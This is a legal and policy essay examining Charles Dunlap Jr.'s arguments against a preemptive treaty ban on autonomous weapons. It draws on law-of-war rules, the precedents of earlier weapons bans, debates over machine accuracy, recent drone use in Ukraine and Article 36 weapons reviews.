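# Charles Dunlap Jr.'s case against a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons

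## The proposed ban and the law it would add to

An autonomous weapon is one that, once someone has activated it, can select and attack targets without any further human decision. Since 2012 human rights groups have pressed governments for a preemptive ban, a treaty that would prohibit such weapons before any army fields them. In *Autonomous weapons and the law*, a post on his blog Lawfire, Charles Dunlap Jr. (2018) called efforts at a ban "profoundly ill-conceived and, frankly, pointless". Dunlap retired from the US Air Force as a major general and deputy judge advocate general, one of the service's most senior lawyers. He went on to teach at Duke University's law school, where in 2018 he directed the Center on Law, Ethics and National Security. He thinks, of high-tech weapons generally, that states should hold every weapon to the existing law of war and should not write a special legal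 regime for each new technology.

### The rules already in place

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a conflict fight, regardless of who was right to start it. Most of its rules on targeting appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined the protocol, but some of the protocol's rules, including proportionality, also bind non-members as customary law, which grows out of the general practice of states.

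Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians. Proportionality applies when the target is lawful, and an attacker must hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Lives and military advantage have no common unit of measurement, so courts ask what a reasonable military commander would have concluded. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a violation. Military necessity permits the force needed to win, within limits set by the principle of humanity, which forbids, for example, attacking a soldier who is too badly wounded to fight.

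Article 36 of the protocol requires each member state to check for itself whether the law would forbid the use of a new weapon it is developing or acquiring.

All these rules apply to autonomous weapons, though none mentions them. Advocates of a ban have mostly sought one through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a Geneva treaty. Its parties can add protocols on particular weapons, as they did for blinding lasers in 1995, but they decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol. Since 2017 a CCW body called the Group of Governmental Experts has handled the subject of autonomous weapons.

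### What counts as autonomous

Most people in the debate start from the definition in a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, which covers any weapon that someone can switch on and then leave to "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. Dunlap quotes this definition but uses "fully autonomous weapons" more narrowly, to mean systems with a machine-learning capability supported by artificial neural networks. Such software adjusts its own behaviour from data in ways its makers may not be able to predict. Dunlap wrote in 2018 that no such weapons existed, but that they could in the coming years.

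The choice matters for weapons such as the Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that the US Navy first put on a ship in 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles. It fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute, and it searches, tracks and shoots by itself because no sailor could react in time. At a panel on 5 April 2018, transcribed in Brookings' *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* (2018), Dunlap said that the gun "has a fully autonomous mode", under human supervision, and that weapons able to select and engage targets had been around for 30 years. Days later, on Lawfire, he gave the same gun as an example of a semi-autonomous weapon.

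Dunlap had two reasons for calling the Phalanx semi-autonomous. One was that humans supervise the gun. But the 2012 directive expressly counts human-supervised weapons as autonomous if they can select and engage targets without more human input after activation. Dunlap did not quote that sentence, which *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* reproduces. His other reason was that the Phalanx can attack only certain groups of targets, such as missiles, boats and planes, that an operator has identified. The Pentagon does define a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. But if "missiles" is specific enough to count, almost any weapon with a programmed list of target types is semi-autonomous, and few are left in the autonomous category. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*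 (2023), a revision of the directive, supports calling the Phalanx autonomous. It exempts from an extra layer of senior approval those "operator-supervised autonomous" systems that defend crewed platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks. That description fits the Phalanx, though the directive does not name it.

This looks more like a loose label than a change of mind, since both times Dunlap argued that the real dispute is about machine learning. The label still matters, because under the Pentagon's definition navies have used autonomous weapons since 1980. A ban can therefore hardly be preemptive, and one that used this definition would remove defensive guns from warships. Under Dunlap's definition, the weapons did not yet exist, so he could object that governments would be banning something nobody yet understood. But his definition would exclude a drone that hunted people without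 supervision using fixed, hand-written rules, even though that is exactly the sort of weapon advocates of a ban fear.

Advocates of a ban also have trouble classifying the Phalanx. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, classes it as merely "automatic" because it runs a pre-programmed sequence in a structured setting, much as a robot arm paints a car. Human Rights Watch also thought such systems less dangerous to civilians because they are defensive and shoot at munitions. But it notes that newer Phalanx models are meant for use against helicopters and small gunboats, which carry people. Its term "fully autonomous weapon" also covers systems whose human supervisor has too little time to intervene, and the operator of the land-based Phalanx has about half a second to overrule it. Human Rights Watch conceded that drawing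 the line would need further study. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still describes the meaning of the term as unsettled.

### The case for a ban

Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* on 19 November 2012, two days before the Pentagon issued its directive. It asked all states to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons by treaty, and to pass national laws to the same effect. In April 2013 it became the coordinator of a new coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, whose founding aim, as Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records, was the same preemptive ban. (The coalition, now Stop Killer Robots, words its demand more broadly, as new international law on autonomy in weapons systems.)

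The first argument concerns distinction. The likely first users had been fighting wars in which combatants often wore no uniform and blended in with civilians, so soldiers had to identify them by what they did. Sensors might be too poor for this, and insurgents could learn to trick them, but Human Rights Watch gave more weight to the problem of judging intentions. Its example is a frightened mother who runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier would recognise her fear and the children's game, but a machine might register two armed people and a third running towards it. Human Rights Watch draws here on the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello, who claim that a system without emotions cannot use its own states to work out what others feel or intend.

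That last step is doubtful. A system might learn to predict what frightened people do without being frightened itself. Machine perception has also come so far since 2012 that a prediction made then about what software could never perceive is a poor basis for a permanent treaty. Lawfare, a national security law site separate from Dunlap's Lawfire, published a similar reply questioning how Human Rights Watch could be certain that a technology in its infancy would never protect civilians better than humans do, in any circumstances of war. A total ban does need something close to that certainty, at least if it is justified on grounds of distinction. A weaker, practical worry remains that armies may field such weapons before the software is good enough, which Human Rights Watch thought very likely.

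Proportionality is harder to reduce to perception. Suppose an autonomous aircraft finds an enemy leader in a city, where cars come and go and a school bus may drive into view. The aircraft must keep revising its estimate of civilian harm and weigh it against the value of killing this particular leader, which can change from moment to moment. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed an "ethical governor" for such cases. The software first checks whether the attack would break a legal constraint, such as the rule of distinction, and, if not, whether orders require it. An algorithm then estimates the chance of an effective strike and the likely harm to civilians. The weapon may fire only if the attack meets every constraint and minimizes collateral damage relative to the military necessity of the target. Arkin thought it was too early to say whether this would work. Human Rights Watch objected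 that proportionality involves more than balancing quantities, because the law leaves it to the common sense and good faith of commanders.

This objection has considerable merit, but it assumes that the machine judges proportionality. A questioner at Brookings observed that commanders, not weapons, normally do this, and Dunlap agreed that commanders bear that responsibility. If an officer weighs the attack before launch and the weapon is limited to a small area and a short time, the objection applies only to what might change after launch. It applies fully when a weapon roams widely or for days.

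Human Rights Watch also makes an argument from compassion, using the example of a child pointing a gun at a robot in a combat zone. Shooting might be lawful, but a human soldier might think of his or her own children, hold fire, and try to capture the child or move off in another direction. Troops also sometimes refuse to fire on their own people, and a ruler with an army of machines would have no mutiny to fear. Dunlap answered at Brookings that anyone who imagines soldiers under fire "exercising all this deliberative compassion" does not know what war is like, and that a machine with no fear of being hit could use force more discreetly. Human Rights Watch had granted that fear and rage lead to attacks on civilians. Neither side offered figures on how often emotion leads soldiers to spare civilians and how often it leads soldiers to kill them, and without such figures the net effect is unknown.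 But the example of the child does expose a limit in Dunlap's position, because the soldier's restraint goes beyond what the law demands, and a machine that obeyed the existing law perfectly would still shoot.

Human Rights Watch also feared that leaders would start wars more easily if they risked no soldiers of their own, and that the burden of the fighting would shift to civilians. It relied mostly on the opinion of the robotics writer Peter W. Singer and other experts that remotely piloted drones had already lowered the threshold for using force. Of its arguments, this one is the least specific to autonomous weapons, because it counts against any technology that keeps soldiers out of danger, including drones, which Human Rights Watch was not asking to ban.

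To these arguments it added the accountability gap, the claim that nobody could fairly answer in law for some unlawful killings by such weapons.

Human Rights Watch wanted states to act before autonomous weapons existed, because states that had invested heavily in the technology would be "reluctant to give it up". The Pentagon was by then spending about $6 billion a year on unmanned systems of all kinds. *Losing Humanity* also draws on the political scientist Armin Krishnan, who argued that once some armies had autonomous weapons that outperformed everything else, using them would become a military necessity, a legal concept that would then favour the weapons. This forecast has held up rather well. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December 2026 that the Pentagon was pressing ahead with a command devoted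 to autonomous warfare. That also makes a preemptive ban harder to obtain, since it was meant to come before such commitments.

### The Martens Clause

Mary Ellen O'Connell, a professor of international law at Notre Dame who gave the main lecture at the Brookings event, argued that states may be bound even if they make no new law. She relied on the Martens Clause, which the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed in 1899 to break a deadlock over the rights of occupying armies. Its modern form, in Additional Protocol I, provides that where no treaty covers a case, civilians and combatants remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

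O'Connell granted that positive law, the law states have consented to, does not necessarily restrict the development of autonomous weapons. But she holds that the Martens Clause belongs to natural law, which binds because of its moral content, whether or not anyone consents. Such a principle needs a global trend in its favour, and she thought one had emerged. Earlier in the lecture she had cited 22 governments that supported a ban, an open letter from the founders and chief executives of 126 robotics and AI companies, and ordinary people's dislike of killer robots. Even if China never joined a treaty, Chinese researchers would hear of a norm with this basis from colleagues abroad.

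Many international lawyers would not infer a prohibition from the clause, as O'Connell does. Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* (2018), which itself relies on the Martens Clause to argue for a ban, sets out the rival readings. Britain took the narrow one before the International Court of Justice in the 1996 nuclear weapons case. It accepted that a weapon is not lawful merely because no treaty forbids it, but argued that the clause does not make a weapon illegal on its own, so one must still point to a rule of customary law. Human Rights Watch fairly replies that this makes the words about humanity and conscience redundant. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position and treated those words as guidance for interpreting other rules when their meaning is in doubt. Only the broadest reading makes them a separate legal standard that can outlaw a weapon. O'Connell drew support from a study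 that the International Committee of the Red Cross had released that same week, but the Red Cross had left this question open, acknowledging a debate over whether the clause is a binding standard or an ethical guideline.

Her evidence of a trend is also thin. Twenty-two governments are a small minority of the world's states. She added that the much larger Non-Aligned Movement wanted action, but states can want action without accepting a prohibition. The clause also applies only to cases no treaty covers. Critics of a ban say the general rules on targeting already cover autonomous weapons, while Human Rights Watch answers that those general rules are not specific law.

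On the British reading, therefore, the clause does not prohibit autonomous weapons. On Cassese's, it can help settle how to interpret an unclear rule but cannot create a new one. Human Rights Watch makes a weaker claim for the clause than O'Connell does, writing that at a minimum it gives states factors to consider when they assess a new weapon. In 2018, the group asked the CCW's members for a mandate to negotiate a new protocol.

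## Dunlap's objection to banning a technology

Dunlap developed his main objection to a new protocol before his 2018 remarks on autonomous weapons, by considering weapons that states had already banned. He set it out in full in *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, a 2015 essay for Just Security, a website on law and national security. States that ban a weapon, he argues, rely on what scientists know at the time, a technological "snapshot in time". Engineers may later find a way to make the weapon kill fewer people than the lawful alternatives do, but Dunlap thinks it "unrealistic to expect" states to loosen existing treaties. An army that obeys the ban must then use a lawful weapon that does more harm. Dunlap concludes that lawmakers should "emphasize effects rather than weapons", and that a technology should be lawful whenever its users comply with distinction, proportionality, military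 necessity and the rule against unnecessary suffering.

Dunlap also theorizes that emotion drives states to ban the wrong things. He cites the historian Jonathan Tucker, who traced the taboo on chemical weapons to an innate aversion to poison, and he suspects that an ancient fear of predators explains the hostility to drones. This adds little to his argument, because a fear can have an evolutionary origin and still be justified, as fear of nerve gas is. The argument depends on his claims about changing science and fixed treaties, and on whether his examples support them.

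### Blinding lasers

The 1995 protocol forbids lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It does not cover lasers that burn people to death, or blindness that a lawful laser causes incidentally. Dunlap attacked this combination in an earlier Just Security essay, *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?*, after the US Navy announced that a ship-mounted laser was ready for combat. The Red Cross had defended the ban by writing that blindness leaves a person "virtually unable to work or to function independently" and that no prosthesis can replace sight. Dunlap found this insulting to blind people and medically outdated. At Brookings he added that researchers at Duke were developing bionic eyes.

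Dunlap's unease is fairly common. Stanford Law School's *The Paradox of Nonlethal Weapons* (2016) also asks whether blindness is really worse than death. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof thinks the ban was a success, but in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) she calls the distinction "morally bizarre".

But the choice between dead and blind assumes that every soldier a laser blinds would otherwise have died. Dunlap quotes a Red Cross claim, which he calls debatable, that 60 percent of war casualties survive and fully recover. If that is even roughly right, an army with blinding lasers would permanently blind many people who would otherwise have recovered from their wounds or not been wounded at all. The lasers also may not have been meant as a merciful substitute for killing, since Drollette (2014) suggests that part of their military appeal was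 that a blinded soldier ties up several others who have to help, while a dead one does not.

Armies can also still use lasers that blind temporarily, such as the dazzlers US forces used in Iraq, and Crootof points out that these can often achieve the same military objective. Dazzlers can do lasting harm, and Vice's *How the US Quietly Field Tests Blinding Laser Weapons* relays a report that "friendly fire" from lasers blinded an American soldier in one eye in 2009. Still, because dazzlers are lawful, it is hard to show that the protocol has forced anyone to kill. Bionic eyes would undermine the ban only once they restored sight reliably, including for soldiers and civilians in poor countries, and a research project at Duke is far from achieving that.

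Human Rights Watch draws the opposite lesson from the same treaty. Its *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum it gave to CCW delegates in November 2015, presents the protocol as proof that states can ban a weapon before anyone fields it. In 1995, too, governments worried that a ban would hold back useful technology. The United States, which had already invested in blinding lasers, pledged to go along if it could still use lasers for targeting and range-finding. Armies still use lasers to guide weapons, and surgeons now routinely use lasers to correct eyesight.

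This answers the snapshot argument, but largely because the protocol's negotiators prohibited one designed effect, permanent blindness, and left the rest of laser technology alone. Dunlap himself recommends something close to this. Nobody can draft a ban on autonomy that way, because autonomy is a way of choosing targets rather than a kind of injury.

Crootof has a different reason for calling the protocol a poor precedent. She combined her own historical study of weapons bans with one by Sean Watts and listed twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed, including that the weapon is ineffective, armies have substitutes, the ban's scope is clear and others can detect violations. Many of these conditions held for blinding lasers, but for autonomous weapons she found only one that clearly favours a ban, the engagement of civil society. Human Rights Watch had conceded that autonomous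 weapons could revolutionize war in a way that blinding lasers would not, and argued that this made a ban more urgent. Crootof replies that it also makes states less willing to give the weapons up. Both arguments can be right. The 1995 protocol shows that a preemptive ban is possible, but it banned a weapon that armies could easily do without.

### Tear gas and mines

Dunlap cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which American tanks fitted with plows buried alive Iraqi soldiers who stayed in their trenches to fight. The law permitted this, but it bars armies from using tear gas in combat, even though police may use it on crowds. Dunlap asks whether temporarily incapacitating soldiers can be worse than burying them alive.

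The chronology of Dunlap's example does not fit. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids tear gas as a method of warfare, opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, so it cannot have dictated the Army's choice in 1991. The United States had renounced the first use of tear gas in war in 1975, except in some defensive situations, but a president could have changed that policy without asking any other government. The example works better as a warning about later wars, though even there the comparison with policing is weak. Police who clear a building with gas arrest the people who come out, whereas an army may shoot them as they emerge, in which case the gas has added to the killing. Soldiers who see a cloud drifting towards them also cannot tell tear gas from nerve gas, and may respond with lethal gas.

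Landmines are especially relevant to Dunlap's objection because the campaign against autonomous weapons copies the campaign against them. *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2014) names the bans on antipersonnel landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers as its models. Dunlap argues that the landmine ban, the 1997 Ottawa Convention, is aimed at old mines that stay live for decades. His counterexample is the CBU-89, an air-dropped weapon that scatters anti-tank and antipersonnel mines which neutralize themselves after a set period. An air force can use it to close an enemy airfield temporarily. A country that has joined the convention may have to blow up the runway instead, which would prevent relief flights from landing there after the war.

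This could happen, though Dunlap leaves out some of the options. The convention covers only antipersonnel mines, so its members may still scatter anti-tank mines, and engineers can repair a runway. A self-neutralizing mine also cannot distinguish a soldier from a child while it is live, and someone has to clear the explosive afterwards. A more serious problem for his argument is that the drafters of the Ottawa Convention knew about such mines. Their ban may have been wrong, but it did not rest on an outdated view of the technology. In 1996, a year before the Ottawa states chose a total ban, the CCW's parties amended their protocol on mines to require that antipersonnel mines scattered from a distance destroy or deactivate themselves.

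### Could a treaty keep up?

The 1996 amendment also shows that states revise weapons treaties, but it made the rules stricter, whereas Dunlap claims that states will not relax a ban. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015), a comment in the Yale Law Journal, uses the amended protocol rather than the Ottawa ban as its guide for regulating autonomous weapons.

A clause requiring periodic review would do less to meet Dunlap's objection than it seems to. The CCW already holds review conferences, but they work by consensus, so one government could block any relaxation of a ban. If a ban instead lapsed after ten years unless everyone renewed it, one government could end it, and arms makers would have a strong reason to keep developing the weapons in the meantime. A state can also withdraw, as several of Russia's neighbours decided in 2025 to do from the Ottawa Convention, but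 it would then be free of the whole treaty.

Dunlap also approves of the reservation the United States made when it accepted the CCW's limits on incendiary weapons. It kept the right to use them where it judged that they would cause fewer casualties than the alternatives, for instance to burn the pathogens in a biological weapons plant. A similar exception for autonomous weapons would fully meet his objection, but it would also remove most of the ban, because the government that wanted to use the weapon would judge whether it saved lives.

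A moratorium fits the problem better than a ban. O'Connell recalled at Brookings that the UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns had called for one in 2013 because he was not convinced that autonomous weapons would meet legal standards. States could lift a moratorium as the evidence came in, so the snapshot argument is much weaker against it than against a permanent, unconditional ban, where the argument is fairly strong.

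Dunlap's argument has another weakness when he applies it to autonomous weapons. Tear gas and dazzling light injure people less than explosives do. A drone that picks its own target carries the same explosive as one with a pilot, so it can save lives only by hitting the right people more often, or by holding fire longer because no soldier is at risk. Dunlap's examples show that a ban can do harm, but they provide no evidence that autonomous weapons would be more discriminating than the weapons armies use now.

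### A duty to use autonomous weapons

Dunlap thinks autonomous weapons may become the means of attack most protective of civilians. At Brookings he said that it might one day be "unethical and even illegal" not to use one, because Article 51 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to use such means.

The duty Dunlap meant is in Article 57(2)(a)(ii), not Article 51, which prohibits attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires those who plan an attack to take "all feasible precautions" in choosing means and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimize incidental harm to civilians. States commonly read "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. The article therefore does not require commanders to use autonomous weapons they don't have, or governments to buy them. A commander who has only a few may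 save them for a harder target.

Dunlap's conclusion would follow, though, if an officer had both a piloted and an autonomous drone, either would destroy the target, and good evidence showed that the autonomous one would kill fewer civilians. That evidence is missing, but if it existed, some opponents of autonomous weapons would accept his conclusion as ethics, if not as law. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, notes in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that Heyns and the philosopher Robert Sparrow would regard such weapons as acceptable, "perhaps even ethically required", if they complied with the law as well as soldiers do.

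### Are machines more accurate?

Heller makes the fullest case that it will come. He says critics compare machines with an idealized soldier who sees clearly and reasons calmly, while real soldiers are tired, frightened and prone to bias. He cites the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner after ignoring data from the ship's combat system showing that the plane was climbing. By contrast, the people who program and activate an autonomous weapon make their decisions before the battle, with time to think.

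Heller also argues that the law requires less judgment of people's intentions than Human Rights Watch supposes. Soldiers surrender through recognized outward acts, such as raising their hands, and civilians usually lose protection because of their actions, whatever their motives. In the case of the mother whose children are playing with toy guns, he says the main task is to recognize that the guns are toys. If they look real, the best clue is what the mother shouts, and he thinks software could understand that as well as a soldier could. As evidence of progress, he cites a commercial system that sorts photos of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78 percent accuracy and a security scanner that recognizes some types of weapon with nearly 95 percent certainty.

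These figures can hide a large number of false alarms. If ten people on a street of 1,000 carry rifles, a system that is right about 95 percent of the armed and 95 percent of the unarmed would pick out nine or ten of the rifles but also flag about 50 people who had none. Roughly five out of six alarms would be false. Soldiers might do worse, but we can't tell from the percentage alone. Heller's conclusion is more careful than his abstract, which says it is "only a matter of time" before machines comply better than humans. By the end he grants that machines may not match soldiers now and that nothing guarantees they ever will.

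Marta Bo, a researcher in international criminal law, calls the claim that autonomous weapons are more accurate than humans "dubious" in her reply, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025). Test results based on a sample of data may not hold in new circumstances, which arise constantly in war. States have not agreed on what error rate would be too high. Above all, nobody has good statistics on how often human soldiers hit the wrong target, so there is no benchmark. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* adds that a weapon's reliability depends on who uses it and where, so one cannot directly compare a machine's score with a human's.

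Bo also objects to comparing humans with machines, because armies combine them. She cites Lavender, software the Israeli military used to select people as targets in Gaza. One source told the magazine +972 that staff spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was male. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because humans approved the strikes, but its use shows how cursory human review can be when people trust a machine too much. Heller cites this tendency as a reason not to rely on human control.

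Heller answered Bo and two other critics in May 2025 in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. On the evidence so far, Bo has the stronger argument about accuracy, but her point about the missing benchmark weakens both sides' arguments. If nobody knows the human error rate, nobody can support Dunlap's claim that autonomous weapons will save civilians or Human Rights Watch's claim that they will kill more.

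### Which weapons are in use

Dunlap told the Brookings audience that the debate concerned "weapons that don't exist". Human Rights Watch had said in 2015 that weapons without meaningful human control did not exist. Crootof wrote that year, in the law review article *The Killer Robots Are Here*, that autonomous weapons were already in use. They disagreed mostly about definitions, which still affect any account of what armies have.

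Heller uses practically the same definition as the Pentagon. He writes that by 2023 armies had gone beyond defensive guns such as the Phalanx and used weapons with a fully autonomous mode offensively in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. He adds that both sides had used such weapons in Ukraine, but he concedes in a footnote that it is unclear whether the drones he names there, the Russian Lancet and the Ukrainian Punisher, ever flew in fully autonomous mode, since a human normally supervises them. He also describes the Lancet as attacking a "preselected target", which would make it semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

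In June 2026, Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), a Lithuanian report based on *New Scientist*, described what it called the first killing of soldiers by fully autonomous drones with AI. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, the Ukrainian manufacturer who supplied the technology, called it a test and said the technology had never gone into wider use. In September, McAuliffe's *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), which defines full autonomy much as the Pentagon does, still described a race towards such weapons.

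Partial autonomy is more common. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("Stopping the development is already impossible", 2026) reported in October that both AI-equipped drones and AI guidance were spreading in the war. Usually, with such guidance, a pilot picks the target and software steers the last stretch, so the drone still hits if jamming cuts the radio link. The Pentagon would call this semi-autonomous. Radio Svoboda's Vasyl Martyshchenko, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator"), quotes a user who says the AI spots and marks a target from a kilometre away, even one the user cannot see.

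None of these reports gives an error rate or a count of civilians hit or spared. They do suggest that armies want the technology to beat jamming and find targets sooner. A drone that jamming cannot stop will hit more of what it aims at, but that does not make it better at telling soldiers from civilians.

Dunlap's statement that the weapons don't exist therefore no longer holds under the Pentagon's definition. It could hold under his own definition only if he meant machines that keep learning after launch, as some of his Brookings remarks suggest. Governments can now examine real weapons and demand data on them, which weakens one part of the snapshot argument, the complaint that they would be banning something nobody had seen. The war in Ukraine has, if anything, strengthened his broader point that the technology will keep changing.

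The test does more damage to the idea of a preemptive ban. Human Rights Watch (2016) wanted a ban before the technology "enters military arsenals". One test does not put a weapon into general use, so states might still act before armies field large numbers of drones that hunt people without supervision. States could also ban weapons already in service, as they did with landmines, but they would have to persuade armies to give up something that works.

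## Weapons review and responsibility under existing law

Dunlap's alternative to a ban relies on each army to keep unlawful weapons out of its arsenal. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires legal reviews of new weapons, which are meant to do this. If these reviews work well, a separate treaty on autonomous weapons may add little.

### How a review works

Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that a government must begin its legal review as soon as it studies a weapon. A light check is enough at that stage, but the review must be more thorough once development begins. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review and cannot rely on the manufacturer's word or another government's review. A material change to an existing weapon makes it count as new. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not qualify, but altering defensive software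 so that it pursues attackers into their own networks would.

Reviewers first check whether Article 36 applies, then whether any treaty or custom specifically prohibits or restricts the weapon, as the 1995 protocol does with blinding lasers. If not, they turn to the general rules, such as those against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or that cannot be aimed at a specific military target. They consider the weapon's normal or expected use, since any weapon can be misused. Some states have standing committees for these reviews, but Article 36 doesn't require one. A single defence official may conduct the review, or even a field commander with a legal adviser, though Buchan doubts that a commander could properly assess complicated AI.

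A state may not use a weapon that would break the law in all circumstances, but if the weapon would do so only in some, the reviewers attach conditions. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. Reviewers could approve it and give commanders a checklist for deciding when to use it.

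Under Article 36, the government that wants a weapon also reviews it. No outside body takes part, and the article sets no penalty for a careless review. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja write in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) that some of the states drafting the protocol in the 1970s proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons, but the idea won little support.

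### What reviewers look at

The law distinguishes weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons used unlawfully. Biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy troops, whereas a rifle is lawful even though a soldier can murder a civilian with it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), Michael Schmitt, who then chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, accused Human Rights Watch of blurring this distinction. He argued that autonomy neither makes a weapon more likely to cause unnecessary suffering nor prevents anyone from directing it at a military target. Because proportionality depends on the circumstances of an attack, he thought weapons reviewers should generally leave it to the commander.

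Human Rights Watch had made Article 36 part of its case for a ban. In *Losing Humanity* it urged states to review robotic weapons from the earliest stage and throughout development, and to apply the Martens Clause in those reviews. It also pointed out that a robot's components may work differently in different combinations. It then in effect reviewed a whole class of weapons before anyone had built them, concluding in what it called an initial evaluation that fully autonomous weapons appeared unable to comply with distinction, proportionality and military necessity.

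Schmitt is right that this isn't grounds to condemn every autonomous weapon, since one that attacks only submarines in the open ocean would seldom come near a civilian. But his distinction is also a problem for Dunlap. If reviewers ask only whether an army could aim the weapon at a lawful target somewhere, nearly all autonomous weapons will pass, and Schmitt doubted that the reviews would impede the development of such weapons as a class. Protecting civilians would then depend almost entirely on the commander.

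Recent writers expect more of weapons reviewers. Buchan thinks reviewers must consider whether a weapon makes distinction and proportionality harder to observe, and attach conditions if it does. Goussac and Liivoja also say these rules may become relevant when reviewers assess military AI. This seems the better view for autonomous weapons. A soldier with a rifle applies the rule of distinction when firing, but an autonomous weapon follows whatever its makers built into it, so its behaviour in a crowd depends on its design as much as on its use.

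### The American directive

The United States, which never joined the protocol, reviews weapons as a matter of policy. It says Article 36 does not reflect customary law. Schmitt disagrees in part. He thinks customary law requires every state to review a new weapon before using it, though not from the earliest stage of study.

The Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons are in Directive 3000.09. The 2012 version, which Schmitt quotes at length, required a legal review before formal development, another before fielding, and tests under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions. Weapons outside certain approved categories needed the consent of two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at both stages. The design of every autonomous weapon had to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Dunlap wrote on Lawfire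 that engineering an appropriate level of judgment into a system that learns is a challenge.

The Pentagon revised the directive in 2023. In July 2026 Tan was still arguing that its definitions needed an update, not an overhaul, so by then the dispute was over how to amend it. The directive is a detailed safeguard but not a very secure one, because the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking any other government.

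### Dunlap's testing norm

Dunlap's standard is stricter than Schmitt's. At Brookings he said that if nobody can reliably say a weapon will operate lawfully and as intended, "then we can't field it", and he accepted that some versions might never qualify. In *Autonomous weapons and the law* he added that a learning system must apply force at least as lawfully as a fully human one. He thought the missing norms concerned testing and evaluation. In his view, armies needed an agreed procedure to give a commander a reasonable basis for believing that a weapon will perform as expected and comply with the law in the situation at hand. He did not think this required a treaty, which he considered unobtainable anyway.

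Dunlap's rule, taken literally, would keep weapons that learn out of service until someone had shown them to be safe, much like the moratorium Christof Heyns proposed. But under Dunlap's rule, each army would decide for itself when the evidence was good enough.

To be 95 percent confident that a drone wrongly attacks civilians in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, an army needs about 3,000 test encounters in a row without a mistake. A drone that erred once in 1,000 encounters would still have roughly a 5 percent chance of getting through that many. An army could run these tests, at least in simulation, but the result holds only if the tests resemble the war, and an enemy has good reason to make sure they don't. Buchan describes attacks in which someone alters the appearance of a school bus so that the software misclassifies it as a military transport. He also warns that, when developers cannot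 explain why a neural network behaves as it does, a good record in tests may be "more luck than judgement".

Dunlap suggested at Brookings that engineers could build the law into the "nodes" of a neural network, while admitting that he was not much of a technologist. Such networks usually spread what they learn across many connections, which makes his suggestion a poor fit. Engineers can more easily put limits around the network, for instance by confining the weapon to a set area. Buchan reaches a similar conclusion from the legal side. If technical experts can't satisfy the reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure, the reviewers may have to restrict it to defence or to stable surroundings, or require direct human control. If that isn't enough, the state cannot deploy the system. This is close to Dunlap's rule, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want the weapon.

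Dunlap expected industry to develop much of the testing method, because machine learning would also run many civilian products and their makers would need to know that the products were safe. Goussac and Liivoja partly support him, noting that manufacturers may hold extensive performance data that reviewers could use, though contracts and proprietary claims can restrict access to it. But a carmaker does not have to test against an opponent who studies the car and tries to make it kill the wrong person, so armies would have to develop those tests themselves.

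Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) raises a different worry, that the standard of civilian protection will gradually decline as states substitute probabilities for legal judgment. Dunlap's standard is vulnerable to this because an army could set its own pass mark, meet it, and consider the legal question settled.

### How many states review weapons, and who checks?

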